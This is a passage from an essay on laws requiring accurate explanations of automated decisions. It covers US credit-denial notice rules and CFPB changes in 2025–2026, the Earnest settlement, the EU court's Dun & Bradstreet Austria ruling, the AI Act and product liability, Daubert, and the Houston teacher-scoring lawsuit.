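Late payments are the main reason under the first method, because she is 20 points short on them and only 15 short on her credit history. Her credit history is the main reason under the second, because she is 35 points short on it and only 25 short on late payments. Both methods comply with the regulation.

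They also assume that each factor has its own points, which may not be true of a machine-learned model. The interpretation gives no method for dividing a joint effect, such as the one from the short history and heavy use of credit in the loan example.

If a bank's letter lists late payments as a principal reason for its decision but its model ignores them, an auditor could easily refute the letter. It is much harder to show that late payments were a factor but not a *principal* one, because the bank can choose among methods that rank the factors differently.

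The creditor answers for the notice. Under the Act, an applicant can sue for her actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. For a class of applicants, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. The regulation excuses a clerical, mechanical or electronic error if the creditor shows that it was unintentional and happened despite reasonable procedures for avoiding it. That exception might cover an employee's one-time choice of the wrong reason code, but probably not errors from an explainer that the bank knew to be wrong about 3% of applicants.

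A creditor that sends its notice through another company isn't liable for that company's mistakes if the creditor supplied accurate information on time and maintained reasonable procedures to prevent violations. This exception doesn't cover reasons that the creditor itself got wrong.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB had issued two circulars about applying these rules to algorithms. Under the 2022 circular, a creditor couldn't excuse a violation by arguing that its technology was too complicated to understand. The 2023 circular required creditors to give specific and accurate reasons and barred them from relying on the CFPB's sample checklist if the actual reason wasn't on it, according to a bankers' association's summary, ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023).

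The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies. It added that it was cutting back its enforcement to what the law requires, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

The circulars were only guidance, so the duty to give accurate reasons survived their withdrawal. The appendix still prohibits ticking the closest reason, which covers much of what the 2023 circular was for. Losing the 2022 circular is more serious, because the CFPB had cited it for the requirement that creditors who use after-the-fact explanation methods be able to validate the methods' accuracy. The official interpretation of the notice rules doesn't mention validation. A bank that never tests its explanation method may still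 break the law by sending false reasons, but no current CFPB guidance states as plainly that the bank must check the method's accuracy.

A larger change followed on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and declared that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (liability for a practice that harms one group more than another, whatever the lender intended). It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists the same three subjects, which don't include the duty to give reasons.

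Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington on 27 May, didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the parties will keep filing arguments until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The CFPB asked the judge in November to uphold the rule (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*). Rouzer (2026) announced the second suit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October, in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. That suit challenges all three changes, and the amended regulation remains in force while the challenge continues (Legal 500, 2026, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*).

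The rule makes the refusal letter more important, even though it did not change the letter itself. Under the amended regulation, a bank no longer commits a violation just by refusing women more often than comparable men. Someone has to show that the bank treated people differently because of their sex, and the bank's stated reasons may be part of that evidence.

On 1 May 2026, the CFPB also dropped the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, so outsiders can learn less by studying the reasons for many denials together.

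### Lenders that regulators have challenged

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of auto lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that the lenders hadn't checked whether their way of selecting reasons produced accurate results, and told them to test and validate it. The lenders changed their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing.

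The CFPB faulted the failure to test but didn't say whether the reasons turned out to be wrong. It named no lender and reported no fine. It writes about institutions in the plural to keep them anonymous, so the finding may concern only one.

The examiners were also more lenient than one reading of the law would suggest. Chung and colleagues think the Act rules out any black-box system whose main factors nobody can isolate, but in the published account of the notices, the examiners asked for validation rather than simpler models.

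In the best-documented case about inaccurate reasons, the state of Massachusetts reached an agreement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) announced the agreement on 10 July 2025, and the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the full allegations.

Earnest's staff chose reasons for refusal from a drop-down menu. The company's models used educational variables such as the rank of the applicant's school and the type of degree, but some versions of the menu lacked some of these. When the real reason wasn't on the menu, staff picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. Sometimes it produced no specific reason, and an employee had to work out why the application had failed without any insight into the model that had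 declined it.

The attorney general alleged that choosing substitute reasons made some notices inaccurate. The mistake she described occurs when staff turn a model's output into standard phrases, so her office didn't have to choose among rival tests of faithfulness. A notice can't give a reason that is missing from the list of standard phrases, and anyone can find the gap by comparing that list with the model's inputs.

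The settlement did not establish that Earnest gave false reasons. The company denied the allegations and admitted nothing, and the settlement document doesn't quote any of the allegedly inaccurate notices or say how many there were. The $2.5 million also covers allegations about race and immigration status, so it doesn't show how much Earnest paid over the notices.

The other terms may be more useful to future applicants. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, parameters and dates of use. It must document its algorithmic decisions and keep that documentation for four years. It must also record each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how Earnest used that prediction. An auditor could use these records to rerun an old decision. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of a consumer application for only 25 months, and it doesn't expressly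 mention the model.

The case also shows that enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the CFPB. Massachusetts used its own consumer protection law to treat the alleged violations of the federal credit rules as unfair and deceptive practices.

### A refusal in Vienna

European law gives people a similar right that extends beyond credit applications. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Chung and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this means an explanation of the person's own case or only a general description of the system.

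The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed what the law demands of an explanation on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer uncreditworthy. The Viennese court that referred the case noted that the agency's later disclosure suggested a very good credit rating, which didn't fit the decision. An Austrian court had already held that the agency owed the customer more information, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought the agency had disclosed enough.

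The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the personal data to reach the result. Like the American reference to factors "actually considered", this requires the explanation to be accurate. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the computation in detail.

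The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A single run of the model can refute such a claim, as with the sentence about $5,000 more income. The Court didn't make this kind of explanation compulsory, but it pointed companies towards something much easier to test than "length of residence".

The Court of Justice also ruled that a company claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The applicant may never see the model, but the company can't decide alone what to withhold. Data protection authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the right to an explanation. The Court of Justice only interpreted the law and left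 the Austrian court to decide what the agency had to disclose.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act contains two further rules about explanations, both for systems it classifies as high-risk. Most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness fall into this category.

| Rule | Who owes information to whom | What it must be like | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The system's developer, to the organisation that uses it | Enough to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with correct and clear instructions | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
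| Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system, to the person affected | "Clear and meaningful" | 2 August 2026 in the original Act |

Article 13 would help the bank more than its applicant. If the bank buys a credit model from a vendor, the vendor must describe to the bank any capacity the system has to provide information that explains its output. But the Act doesn't specify how faithful that information must be. Chung and colleagues complained in 2024 that the article set no tangible threshold for transparency and left the details to the EU's new AI bodies. They feared that companies would treat compliance as a formality.

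Under Article 86, the applicant could ask the bank to explain the AI system's role in its decision and the main elements of that decision. This right covers more cases than the GDPR's because it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. It doesn't expressly require the explanation to be accurate, although a court could well decide that a false explanation isn't "meaningful". The right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it.

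An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to the dates in the table. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original start date appears to stand. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably face a dispute over whether it applied to the bank.

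The penalties for violating the two articles also differ. A developer who violates Article 13 could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 86 isn't on the list of duties that carry this fine, so its penalties depend more on national law.

### When a company won't disclose its evidence

Chung and colleagues expected the strongest pressure for explanations to come from a proposed AI Liability Directive, under which courts could sometimes presume that a fault in an AI system had caused a claimant's loss. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI, contains a similar mechanism. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

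Suppose a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, and the manufacturer blames the condition of the road. The pedestrian must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the braking records, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the car was defective.

Disclosure may not be enough if nobody can understand the records. The court must therefore also presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical complexity. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence.

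The directive sets no standard of accuracy for explanations, but once the court presumes a defect, it shifts the disadvantage of an untestable explanation to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then needs evidence that the road was to blame, and an explanation that nobody can check is unlikely to provide it.

None of this would help the refused applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination.

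### Testability in American courts

A party to a lawsuit can also offer an explanation as evidence. Suppose the applicant sues the bank, and her expert runs an explainer and wants to testify that the model relied on her postcode. A federal judge would first decide whether the jury may hear that testimony.

The main precedent is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. Two children with birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug against morning sickness. The lower courts had rejected their experts' evidence because it didn't rest on generally accepted methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test. Judges should consider several factors:

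- whether people can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards for using it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

For the first factor, the Court quoted Popper on falsifiability and the philosopher Carl Hempel, who wrote that the statements in a scientific explanation "must be capable of empirical test".

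Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in a separate opinion, objected that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by the claim that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability. He suspected that some federal judges would be too, and he didn't want them to become amateur scientists.

His doubt has some force. The claim that the model relied on her postcode is easy to test, but being testable doesn't make it reliable. The Court's other questions are more useful here. The applicant's expert would have to say whether anyone had tested the explainer on models like the bank's, and how often it had been wrong. The bank's expert would face the same questions if he used an explainer to defend the letter.

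*Daubert* concerns the reliability of a method more than the truth of its conclusion. If the judge admits the evidence, the other side can still argue that the explanation is false. The judge excludes evidence from an unreliable method, and the party that offered it may lose the case as a result, but *Daubert* imposes no penalty for sending someone a bad explanation.

A party might avoid these questions by submitting the software's output without an expert. To prevent this, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence in August 2025. Machine-generated evidence that would have to meet the standards for expert testimony if a witness presented it would also have to meet them without a witness. The bank would have to show that a printout of SHAP scores rested on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempts simple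 scientific instruments.

The public could comment on proposed Rule 707 until 16 February 2026. A new rule of evidence also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress must have time to object, so the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

### Scores that teachers couldn't check

In one case, people successfully challenged a system because they couldn't verify its results, without first proving them wrong. The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by using software to estimate, from test scores, how much each teacher had added to students' progress. The district could use low ratings as grounds for ending a teacher's employment. SAS, the company that supplied the software, kept its source code and other details secret, even from the district.

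The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal court ruled on the district's request to dismiss the claims in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information he was given, and the district didn't check them. The district admitted that it wouldn't promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

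The court rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use. The Constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and the district's aims, which even a crude measure could provide. But the court allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial. Teachers with a protected interest in their jobs had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, so they might lose those jobs through an error in the data or the code.

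The judge reasoned that if a public agency adopts a secret algorithm that is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy, so he didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. The district therefore had to answer for its choice of software, even though it hadn't written the code and couldn't inspect it.

The refused applicant couldn't bring the same claim against a private bank, because the constitutional right to a fair procedure binds only public bodies. The Houston case never went to trial. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores while the scores remained unverified.
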